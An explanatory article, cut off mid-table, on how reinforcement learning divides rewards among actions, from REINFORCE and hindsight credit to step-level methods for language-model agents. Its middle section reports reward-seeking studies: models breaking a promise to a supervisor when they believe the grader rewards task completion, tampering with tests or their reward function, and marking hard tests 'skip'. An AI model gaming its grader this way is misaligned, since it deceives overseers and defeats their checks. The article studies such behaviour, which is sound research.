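# Inferring which behaviour and which state of the world produced a reward

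## What a reward tells a learner and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores on its own behaviour instead of from worked examples. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high rewards become more frequent. The reward usually arrives without any explanation. A chatbot's answer may earn the same high reward because it was correct, because it sounded correct, or because the person who read it had no time to check. Finding out which explanation is right requires reasoning backwards from the reward to the behaviour and the state of the world that produced it.

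An agent, the learning program, repeatedly observes part of its surroundings and chooses an action. The action changes the surroundings, and the agent may then receive a reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's goal as learning a policy, a rule of behaviour, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. The world state is everything outside the agent's choice that affects the outcome, whether or not the agent can observe it.

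One run from start to finish, such as a game or a conversation, is an episode. The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return, and many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the return.

A few lines of code can compute the reward for a board game. No one can write such code for a helpful letter or a tactful reply, so developers ask people to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores the policy's answers in the raters' place. The evaluator is the person, program or model that issues the score. RLHF requires reasoning backward from a judgement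 to its cause twice. Training the reward model requires inferring what the raters liked from their choices, and training the policy requires inferring what earned the reward from the reward model's score alone.

### What one number can hide

A learner may not know which of its actions mattered. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, posed this as the credit assignment problem in 1961. In a game such as chess, each success follows what Minsky, as quoted by Pignatelli and colleagues, called "a vast number of internal decisions", and the learner has to decide how much each one contributed. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could be given a millionth of the credit. That works only when the decisions contribute more or less independently, which they do not in chess. Pignatelli and colleagues' survey gives a much smaller example, in which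 an agent makes several choices in a row and only the first affects whether it reaches the rewarded square. A successful run also includes the later choices, and the final score of 1 does not show which choice mattered.

This problem is severe for language models. Their training commonly gives one reward at the end of an episode, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out, so the return for every action equals that reward. A sound argument and a blunder in the same answer get the same score. Algorithms can divide the score among actions, but only by using information or assumptions that the score does not supply.

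A reward also doesn't show how much the state of the world contributed to it. A good outcome may follow from a good decision or from luck, and the learner often sees only some of the circumstances that would distinguish the two. Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives the example of a firm whose sales may fall because the economy has weakened, which is no evidence against the firm's strategy. Managers can often recognise this because they know how product quality affects sales and can break a low profit down into weak sales or high production costs. With only the profit figure, they could not know whether to change anything.

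The learner also doesn't know what the evaluator saw, which may be only part of what happened, or what the evaluator cared about, and the score depends on both. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else, and that people's beliefs about the means distort the result. For example, a reader who rewards footnotes may like them for their own sake, but more likely believes that answers with footnotes contain fewer errors. In that case, an invented footnote earns the reward while adding an error.

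### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot's answers are right half the time. The evaluator can check an answer 20% of the time, and whether a check is possible has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. The evaluator approves every right answer, and approves a wrong one only when unable to check it. Four cases are possible:

| Answer | Can the evaluator check? | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
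| Right | Yes | 0.1 | Approve |
| Right | No | 0.4 | Approve |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.1 | Reject |
| Wrong | No | 0.4 | Approve |

The probability of approval is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved answer was wrong is the probability that an answer is both wrong and approved, divided by the probability of approval.

P(wrong | approved) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.444

The approval raises the chance that the answer is right from 0.5 by less than six percentage points. A rejection would show that the answer is wrong, since the evaluator rejects only wrong answers, but only one verdict in ten is a rejection. A yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit of uncertainty, and this evaluator's verdict removes about 0.11 bits on average.

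An evaluator may approve wrong answers when it can't check them. If it can check a fraction c of the answers, the chance that an approved answer was wrong is (1 − c) / (2 − c). That chance is a third when the evaluator can check half the answers and about 9% when it can check 90%. It reaches 0 only when the evaluator can check every answer.

Collecting more scores does not necessarily help. Suppose an observer watches for long enough to learn that the approval rate is 90%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would produce this rate if the evaluator checked every answer, but so would a chatbot that is never right if the evaluator checked only one answer in ten and approved the rest. The observer cannot distinguish these cases from the approval rate without knowing something about the evaluator.

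### What the learner knows besides the score

The observer in this example has only the verdicts. A learner usually has more information, because the training procedure records what the policy observed, what it did and what reward followed. The record doesn't include the reward that a different action would have produced.

Demski contrasts this with learning to predict. A forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance and then sees rain knows that a higher forecast would have been better. Someone who acts and receives a reward of 7 learns only that this action brought 7 on this occasion. Another action might have brought 9 or 2. Even a learner who knew exactly which action produced each reward would still not know whether that action was a good one.

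Suppose the chatbot in the approval example gave a wrong answer and got an approval. Its record contains the whole answer, but not whether the evaluator checked it or that the right answer would have earned the same approval. Repetition provides some of this missing information. A policy that is always right gets approval every time and a policy that is right half the time gets it 90% of the time, so a learner that tries both will eventually find a difference in average reward. Average reward differs by 0.1, though, while accuracy differs by 0.5. As Demski notes, this averaging also seems to require that the learner meet the same situation repeatedly.

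### Reasoning about reward and being shaped by it

So far the word "learner" has covered two different things. In the usual training procedure, the policy never receives its reward as input. After each episode, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters slightly before the next one begins. The network doesn't need any concept of reward for this to work. A large language model, however, has been trained on a lot of text about how developers train and grade AI systems, and it can reason about what a grader will probably reward before it answers.

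In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people habitually confuse an agent's reward with its goal. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce one. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Someone who enjoys a slice of pizza with friends becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Reward strengthens thoughts about reward itself only if the person was already having them.

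Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and picking up rubbish. Later the robot discovers that the button changes its parameters. Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, since nothing in its history has strengthened the pursuit of button presses.

Training selects for policies that get high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce policies that want reward, because selection cannot be so specific. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. Reward likewise cannot single out the desire for reward from the other things that accompany it. Turner also discounts mathematical guarantees that an algorithm will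 find the reward-maximising policy, because they assume much fuller exploration than a real agent can survive. Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and do not learn to predict their consequences.

The replies concentrated on cases where earning reward differs from doing the task. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, objected in a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Turner's essay that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing whatever should bring reward will tend to outperform trying to do the task, so training will favour it over time. He later added that incomplete exploration could plausibly leave a learner with the task as its aim only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden pointed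 to human feedback, where a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what will make the human give the highest reward. The approval example supports Finnveden's point, because a chatbot that could tell when the evaluator was unable to check its answers would lose no reward by being wrong on those occasions. Steve Byrnes was less sure that a small advantage in reward determines which policy training favours. Other features of the training algorithm may favour a policy that earns slightly less, and a learner whose early rewards all coincided with finished tasks might come to want the task, the reward, or both.

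In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner later withdrew the argument that a system would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal, since language models have already learned the concept when reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A reader replied that recent models do seem to want to "solve the task", but that the "task" in this sense is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the tests can count as solving it.

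Experiments on language models have since made part of this dispute measurable. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved partway through training), all from before any safety training, and trained two versions of each on invented documents. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. At a late checkpoint, the version that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures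 were 40% and 24%.

That is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader drove the behaviour, and that they mattered more as training went on. It does not test Turner's definition, because in the 87% condition the same behaviour led to both the reward and the finished task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to testing it. The prompt contained an instruction and a hint that a different output would earn "reward". The model increasingly followed the hint as training progressed, but did not exploit it when the researchers named the field "cost" or "loss" instead. Even so, one of the researchers wrote of the underlying motive that "we can't tell what it is". Part of the difficulty, according to Redwood Research, is that when a single reward comes at the end, a model that wants reward for the whole episode behaves identically to one that wants the highest return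 on its current action.

The two kinds of learner can also be wrong about a reward in different senses. A model that reasons about its grader can simply hold a false belief. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, describe how a model may correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to usually reduce such errors, though training provides no signal to correct a false belief that doesn't lower the model's reward.

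"Misjudge" is a figure of speech when applied to a policy that reward has merely shaped, because the policy has no beliefs about why the reward came. Training has strengthened something that accompanied the reward but that the evaluator did not mean to encourage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the same team's shorter account of its work, gives the example of a coding model that might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever reasoning about the reward process. New beliefs about the grader should change what a reward-seeking model does, but should not change a habit like this one.

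## How learning algorithms divide reward among past actions

The way a training algorithm divides a reward among past actions determines which behaviours the reward strengthens. The reward may come only once, at the end of an episode with hundreds of actions, and the algorithm has to turn it into an adjustment for each action. The simplest rule credits every action with all the reward that came after it. This misjudges many individual actions, but the errors average out over many episodes. The more elaborate rules are mostly designed to reach the right average with fewer episodes.

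### The policy gradient

A policy assigns a probability to each action it could take. Policy gradient methods run the policy, see what return followed each action, and make that action more or less probable accordingly. Ronald Williams described the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. One round of it goes like this:

1. Run the policy for an episode and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each action, add up the rewards that came after it. Earlier rewards don't count, because the action can't have caused them.
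3. Subtract a baseline, usually the average return that the policy gets from that state.
4. Find the change in the network's parameters that would make the action more probable, multiply it by the result of step 3, and apply a small fraction of it. A negative result makes the action less probable.

In symbols, and leaving out the discount factor, the update is proportional to

Σₜ (Gₜ − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

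Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, V(sₜ) is the baseline in state sₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises a quantity fastest. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes the reasoning behind step 2 as "post hoc ergo propter hoc", the fallacy of treating whatever came before an event as its cause.

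The chatbot in the earlier example is right half the time, and its evaluator can check one answer in five and approves everything else. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the average reward is 0.9, which is the baseline. A right answer always earns approval, so it gets a credit of 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. A wrong answer that the evaluator couldn't check also gets +0.1, and training makes it more probable exactly as if it had been right. But out of 100 wrong answers, about 80 get +0.1 and 20 get −0.9, for a total of 8 − 18 = −10, or −0.1 per wrong answer. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable overall, even though most of them get positive credit.

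These averages, +0.1 for a right answer and −0.1 for a wrong one, are the advantages of the two actions, or how much better or worse each does than the policy's usual behaviour. The policy gradient works without calculating them, as long as its errors cancel out.

The baseline isn't strictly necessary either. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares leaving it out to giving a chief executive a share of every quarter's earnings without knowing whether the earnings were good. Every approved answer then gets a full +1. Right answers earn approval more often, so they still become more likely and wrong ones less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But the updates are noisier. If a single adjustable number sets the chatbot's odds of answering correctly, the update's variance is about eleven times as large without the baseline, so training needs roughly eleven times as many episodes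 to estimate the direction equally well.

Luck can make the noise far worse. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a game in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and its return is that number plus 100 if a fair coin lands heads. For any given toss, picking 1 returns exactly 1 more than picking 0. But the coin gives the return a standard deviation of 50, and a baseline can't remove this because nobody knows the result of the toss beforehand. After 10,000 plays, half with each choice, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1, as large as the difference.

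Once the toss is over, though, the algorithm may be able to use its result. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is learning to play soccer and joins a game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and they win. An ordinary baseline assumes a teammate of average strength, so the result is better than predicted and the algorithm reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. A baseline that includes Megan's skill, known only afterwards, would have predicted the win and left Alice with almost no credit. Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a baseline keeps the average update correct and never makes the credits noisier, provided that the extra information is independent of the agent's action. If Megan had played well because of Alice's passes, subtracting Megan's performance would also subtract credit that Alice deserved.

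### Temporal-difference learning and recent actions

Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the episode to end. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state. After every step, the algorithm compares the critic's old prediction with the reward that has just arrived plus the critic's new prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If δ is positive, the situation looks better than it did before the action, and the algorithm credits the action. The algorithm also moves the old prediction towards the new one. Methods that train a policy on a critic's predictions are called actor-critic methods. The best known in language model training is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

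In the basic form, credit travels backwards one step per episode. Suppose a reward arrives only after the hundredth action and all the critic's predictions start at zero. The first successful episode changes only the prediction for the last state before the reward, and the next one changes the prediction for the state before that. Li and colleagues prove that the prediction for the first state changes only after about as many episodes as there are steps.

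Practical versions speed this up by also giving each action a share of later prediction errors. A setting called λ controls the share, and an error k steps after the action has weight (γλ)ᵏ. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, the weight is 0.54 for an error ten steps later and about 0.002 for one a hundred steps later. These methods therefore use how recent an action is as a proxy for how relevant it is. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, accept that time is a reasonable proxy for cause and effect but point out that it is only a rule of thumb, which learning could improve on.

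The rule of thumb works badly when an early choice has a late effect. For example, picking up an umbrella in the morning keeps someone dry in an afternoon shower, whatever happens in between. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a 50-step version of this problem in which only the first choice matters, because it decides whether the final reward is +0.02 or −0.02. At every other step the agent receives −0.08 or +0.12 at random, and over an episode those rewards add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An algorithm that divides reward by closeness in time will base most of its updates on that noise. The paper also finds that ordinary actor-critic methods are still the better choice when informative feedback follows soon after the action.

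A second weakness of critics is that they cannot distinguish world states that look the same to the agent. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an agent whose choice leads to one of two situations that look identical but later yield different rewards. The critic predicts the same average for both, so δ is the same whichever action the agent took, and more episodes do not help. REINFORCE would eventually find the difference between the actions, because it uses the rewards that actually followed rather than a prediction based on what the agent could see.

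Passing credit backwards can also reward parts of a system that contribute nothing. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an early scheme for learning systems made of many small rules, in which each successful rule passed part of its reward back to the rule that had activated it. Some rules accumulated large rewards just by activating useful rules, and this proved difficult to prevent.

### Working backwards from the outcome

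Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced, starts from the outcome and asks which actions it makes more likely in retrospect. The method compares two probabilities: h(a | s, outcome), the probability that the agent took action a in state s given what happened later, and π(a | s), the probability of taking it before anything was known. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

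A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the chance of this outcome, and a ratio above 1 means it made the outcome more likely. The ratio does not depend on the time between the action and the outcome, so a choice made a thousand steps earlier can receive full credit.

Right answers make up 55.6% of the chatbot's approved answers (h) and 50% of all its answers (π), a ratio of 1.11. For wrong answers, the ratio is 0.444 / 0.5 = 0.89. The version of the method that uses whole returns calculates an action's credit by multiplying the return by (1 − π/h). An approved right answer gets +0.1 and an approved wrong answer gets −0.125. A rejected answer gets 0 because its return is 0.

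The table compares this rule with the ordinary baseline of 0.9 and with a baseline that accounts for whether the evaluator could check the answer, which is the kind that would have helped Alice.

| Answer | Could the evaluator check? | Ordinary baseline | Baseline that includes the check | Hindsight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Right | No | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
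| Wrong | Yes | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | No | +0.1 | 0 | −0.125 |

All three rules average +0.1 for right answers and −0.1 for wrong ones, so the learner eventually learns the same thing from each. Only the ordinary baseline ever rewards a wrong answer in a single episode. The baseline that includes the check makes no update when the evaluator approved without looking, because those approvals carry no information. The hindsight rule is the least noisy, with an update variance one sixty-fourth of the ordinary baseline's.

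The hindsight rule requires knowing that 44.4% of approved answers are wrong, and someone who already knew that would hardly need the rule. In practice, a network has to learn the hindsight probabilities from the same episodes that the policy learns from. Ramesh and colleagues note that these probabilities change whenever the policy changes, so the network has to keep relearning them. They suggest that inaccurate hindsight models may be the main obstacle to wider use of these methods.

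### Skill and luck

Two people buy lottery tickets and one of them wins a million dollars. Both did the same thing, and the expected reward was the same for both. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use this story to introduce an exact way of splitting a return. They treat chance as a second, imaginary player that chooses what happens after each of the agent's actions, and show that (leaving discounting aside)

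return = average return + effects of the agent's actions + effects of chance

The effect of each of the agent's actions is its advantage. The effect of each chance event is the value of the resulting state minus the average value of the states that could have resulted.

Li and colleagues built a small problem, SkillLuck, to test whether algorithms can distinguish skill from luck. The agent's first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines the reward, with one choice earning 1 and the other 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip sets the reward to 1 or 0, whatever the agent does. No other action affects the reward.

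Suppose the agent chooses every action at random. The skill branch is then worth 0.5 on average because the last action is right half the time, and the luck branch is worth 0.5 because of the coin. The starting position is therefore also worth 0.5, so the first action has an advantage of 0 whichever branch it selects. On the skill branch, the last action has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 if it is the winning choice and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 if it isn't. On the luck branch, both choices for the last action are worth 0.5, so each has an advantage of 0.

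A win thus breaks down as 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 on the skill branch, where the middle term is due to the agent's last action, and as 1 = 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 on the luck branch, where the last term is due to the coin. REINFORCE cannot distinguish these cases using a single episode. It gives each action in either episode 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the undeserved credit cancels only when the coin lands the other way in later episodes.

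Li and colleagues also find the advantages unsatisfactory. They argue that the first action on a successful run down the skill branch deserves some credit, because the last action could not have won without it. They instead use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. Each participant receives the average of what they add across all the orders in which the participants could have joined.

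To apply this to an episode, the method replays it with some of the actions replaced by fresh choices from a baseline policy, and keeps chance events the same wherever the replay follows the original. Take a win on the skill branch, with random choice as the baseline policy:

- With only the last action replaced, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.5.
- With only the first action replaced, it falls to 0.75. Half the time the replay picks the skill branch again and the original last action still wins, and half the time it picks the luck branch, which pays 0.5 on average.
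- With both replaced, it falls to 0.5.

Replacing the first action lowers the reward by 0.25 if the last action is still in place and by nothing if the last action has already been replaced, so the first action's credit is the average, 0.125. Replacing the last action lowers the reward by 0.5 if the first action is still in place and by 0.25 if it has already been replaced, so the last action's credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.5, the amount by which the episode's reward exceeded the average.

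On the luck branch, replacing the last action doesn't change the reward, because the coin lands the same way in the replay. When the original run was a win, replacing the first action lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.75, again because half the replays switch branches.

| Action in a winning episode | REINFORCE, one episode | Advantage | Counterfactual Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, first action | +0.5 | 0 | +0.125 |
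| Skill branch, last action | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| Luck branch, first action | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Luck branch, last action | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The third row looks odd because Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs gives the first action more credit on the skill path than on the luck path. That is true when credit is averaged over coin tosses, because a losing toss gives the first action −0.25, which brings the luck path's average to 0, compared with 0.125 for the win by skill. It isn't true of a single lucky win. Choosing the luck branch was a cause of that win, since the coin had landed in the agent's favour and the other branch might have given no reward, but the choice was no better on average. Even an exact account of what caused an outcome can therefore give high credit to a choice that an agent shouldn't learn to repeat, and averaging over episodes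 has to correct this.

SkillLuck had 100 steps, and Li and colleagues ran each method from 50 random starting points. Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat theirs. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method did best, and both REINFORCE and PPO failed. In a similar problem with even stronger noise, where only the first of 100 actions mattered, their method found the best policy in every run, against about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. Their method has this advantage because a replay shares its noise with the original episode, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the noise. But replays take extra computation and require a simulator that can return to an earlier state. In a third problem, a chain in which every action had to be right, their method needed fewer episodes than its rivals but not fewer simulated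 steps overall.

Whether the first action in SkillLuck *should* get credit depends on what the agent would otherwise have done and what it will do next, even when the action and its position in the game stay the same. Under random play, choosing the skill branch has an advantage of 0. If the agent still picks its branch at random but has learned to make the winning last choice 90% of the time, the skill branch is worth 0.9, the starting position is worth 0.7, and choosing the skill branch has an advantage of +0.2. If the agent makes the winning choice only 10% of the time, the advantage is −0.2, and choosing the skill branch is a mistake.

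Li and colleagues show the same dependence in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. When the baseline is random behaviour, nearly all of the 13 steps in the best route get similar credit, because a random agent would probably have got any of them wrong. When the baseline is an agent that already knows how to walk towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none. In both comparisons, picking up the key gets about as much credit as opening the door, even though picking up the key earns no immediate reward.

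### Whether learning to act requires a model

Replays need a simulator, critics need predictions and hindsight ratios need learned probabilities. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that there is a general reason for these requirements. To learn anything, a system needs to know which direction of change would probably be an improvement. A forecaster can learn this from outcomes, but an agent cannot learn it from reward alone. Demski concludes that an agent has to learn to predict how well things will go first, then use those predictions to judge actions.

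Actor-critic methods fit this description. They count as "model-free", but the critic predicts the return. Demski also objects to model-free methods that learn by running a policy many times in a simulator, calling this "100% cheating" because the simulator is an excellent model of the environment that someone else has supplied. Dividing experience into episodes also assumes that nothing done in one game affects the rewards in the next, which an animal learning about its surroundings can't count on.

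Readers of the essay's first version raised REINFORCE as the obvious counterexample. Without a baseline it makes no predictions, yet in the chatbot example it still ends up favouring right answers. Demski accepted that an algorithm can follow the right direction on average without ever being able to compute it, and added a section on this. The remaining reservation is that situations must recur. This assumption, called ergodicity, means that the environment keeps returning to the same states and that the effects of the agent's earlier actions eventually disappear. Demski grants that the real world may satisfy it in principle, but only over times longer than the universe will last.

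This example refutes the strong claim that learning to act always requires learned predictions, but it is consistent with a weaker claim that learning to act requires some knowledge of how actions connect to feedback. REINFORCE works because its designers built in the knowledge that an action affects only later rewards, that an episode has a known end, and that comparable episodes will keep coming. Mesnard and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method requires only the ability to simulate episodes and to compute their returns and the probabilities of the actions. Demski objects to requiring that ability. The disagreement is partly about whether to call such built-in knowledge a model.

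This reservation matters less where situations can be repeated. Developers training a language model can give it the same prompt as many times as they like, which provides the repetition the method needs, but a firm deciding on a merger cannot repeat the decision. A neural network may not need exact repetition, since an update in one situation also changes its behaviour in similar ones, but then which situations the network treats as similar becomes another assumption about what earned the reward.

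Repetition also helps only if there is some variation between episodes. If the evaluator could never check the chatbot's answers, right and wrong answers would both average 1, their advantages would both be 0, and no number of episodes would distinguish them. For some problems, it can be proved that no method of analysing the record can identify the cause, even without noise.

### One score for a whole answer

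*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as fast becoming the standard algorithm for training language model agents. GRPO uses the crudest rule for dividing reward, which gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit. It samples a group of attempts at the same task, scores each one, and uses the group's average score as the baseline, so it needs no critic. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and three attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.375. Every token in a successful attempt then gets a credit of +0.625 and every token in a failed attempt gets −0.375, before the algorithm rescales the numbers. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

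Many tokens share that one number. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a mathematics competition. Zhang also cites a tool-using agent that took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task to fix bugs in real software. In the setting that *AdaStep* (2026) addresses, a single action can run to thousands of tokens, and the agent receives no reward until a final 1 or 0. When an attempt fails, a wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of sensible actions after it. If the attempt succeeds anyway, the wrong call gets the same bonus as every other action, which is one way models learn faulty reasoning from correct answers.

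Averaging still works in principle because routine formatting occurs in both successes and failures, so its credits tend to cancel. Zhang notes that the method does reasonably well on shorter tasks. It can go wrong on longer ones. Zhang reports that the developers of the training system RAGEN saw agents start repeating the same safe actions, a pattern they named the "echo trap". Zhang treats this as one study's finding rather than a general law.

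Methods published in 2026 try to work out which steps mattered. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a stretch of an attempt by letting the model continue several times from the beginning of the stretch and several times from its end. If two out of eight continuations succeed from the beginning and six out of eight from the end, the stretch has raised the success rate by 0.5, and its tokens get extra credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the score for the whole attempt with a comparison of individual steps, and changes the weight given to each from one decision to the next.

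The method in *Self-Credit* (2026) requires fewer resources. The model writes summaries of its own progress as it works and cites the turns it considers critical. The algorithm then compares cited actions in successful and failed attempts and gives those turns more weight. On difficult search and research tasks, the method outperformed its strongest competitors. Zhang warns that in related methods, where a model grades its own steps, the model may systematically overrate them. Comparing successes with failures offers some protection because it ties the model's assessment of a turn to results.

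In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate the hindsight ratio with a calculation that added less than 0.1% to training time. They combine eight attempts at the same task into one network of paths by merging the states that the attempts share, then estimate the chance of eventual success from each state. If each action always has the same result, an action's hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after it divided by the chance before it. An action that raises the chance from 30% to 60% has a ratio of 2. Its credit is the logarithm of that ratio, about 0.69, even if later mistakes made the attempt fail.

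Zhu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and three other step-level methods, using language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | How it credits a step | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
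|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same credit for every step | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| HCAPO | Hindsight probabilities from the language model itself | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GiGPO | Compares attempts that passed through the same state | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| GraphGPO | Progress along the shortest known path to the goal | 91.0 | 94.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | Change in the estimated chance of success | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

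On ALFWorld, every step-level method beat GRPO by at least 15 points, and the step-level methods differed from each other by much less. The gains on WebShop were smaller, and HCAPO did slightly worse than GRPO there with the larger model. These comparisons are fair to the extent that Zhu and colleagues trained the methods with the same settings. According to Zhang, gains from different papers can't be used to rank the methods because the models, tasks and computing budgets differ.

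Better training results also don't prove that a method has found the steps that caused success. Zhang distinguishes methods that restore an earlier state and try something else from methods that estimate what would have happened instead, and treats the estimates as stand-ins until someone has checked them against real reruns. Reruns are hard to do properly with agents because web pages change, a request to another program may fail the second time, and feeding the same text back into a model does not restore the state of everything outside it.

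GraphHCA's formula relies on actions having fixed results. This assumption fails on SkillLuck's luck branch, where a coin toss decides success. The chance of success is 0.5 before the last action and 1 after a winning toss, so the formula would give the last action a credit of 0.69 for the result of the toss. Only the other tosses would correct this error.

None of these methods checks whether the final score is correct. If an evaluator approves a wrong answer because one paragraph made it sound convincing, that paragraph raised the chance of approval, and a method that assigns credit accurately will reinforce it more than GRPO would.

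## Proofs that observation alone cannot identify the cause

Critics and hindsight ratios extract more information from the record of what happened, but sometimes the record cannot identify the cause, no matter how many more episodes of the same kind are added. Researchers have proved this for an agent that never tries the action that would reveal the cause, and for an agent whose reward may itself be wrong.

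### A failure with two possible causes

Many agents plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. When such an agent does badly, its decision rule may have ignored a good forecast, or a bad forecast may have misled a good rule. Developers need to know which, because training the rule against misleading forecasts can reinforce bad decisions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, define the two shares of the blame with a thought experiment that keeps the decision rule and swaps its world model for a perfect one:

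loss due to the rule = best possible return − return with a perfect model

loss due to the model = return with a perfect model − actual return

The two add up to the total loss. The model's share can be negative, because a wrong forecast may happen to lead a poor rule to a good action.

The first theorem states that for any total loss c, up to the largest reward available in one step, there is a family of worlds that produce identical episodes but divide the loss in every possible proportion. The construction for c = 1 can be pictured as three doors. The agent opens one in the first step and collects a reward in the second. One room pays 1 and the other pays nothing.

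- The left door always leads to the empty room.
- The middle door leads to the paying room with probability 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from world to world.
- The right door always leads to the paying room.

The agent's world model wrongly predicts that every door leads to the empty room. Its decision rule is also flawed, because it compares only the left and middle doors. The rule picks the left door when the two look equally good, which they always do under this model, so the agent opens the left door and gets 0. With a perfect model, the same rule would choose the middle door whenever that door had any chance of giving a reward, and would get 1 − λ on average. The best possible return is 1, from the right door. The rule is therefore responsible for a loss of λ and the model for a loss of 1 − λ.

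| λ | Chance that the middle door pays | Loss due to the rule | Loss due to the model | Every recorded episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Left door, reward 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Left door, reward 0 |
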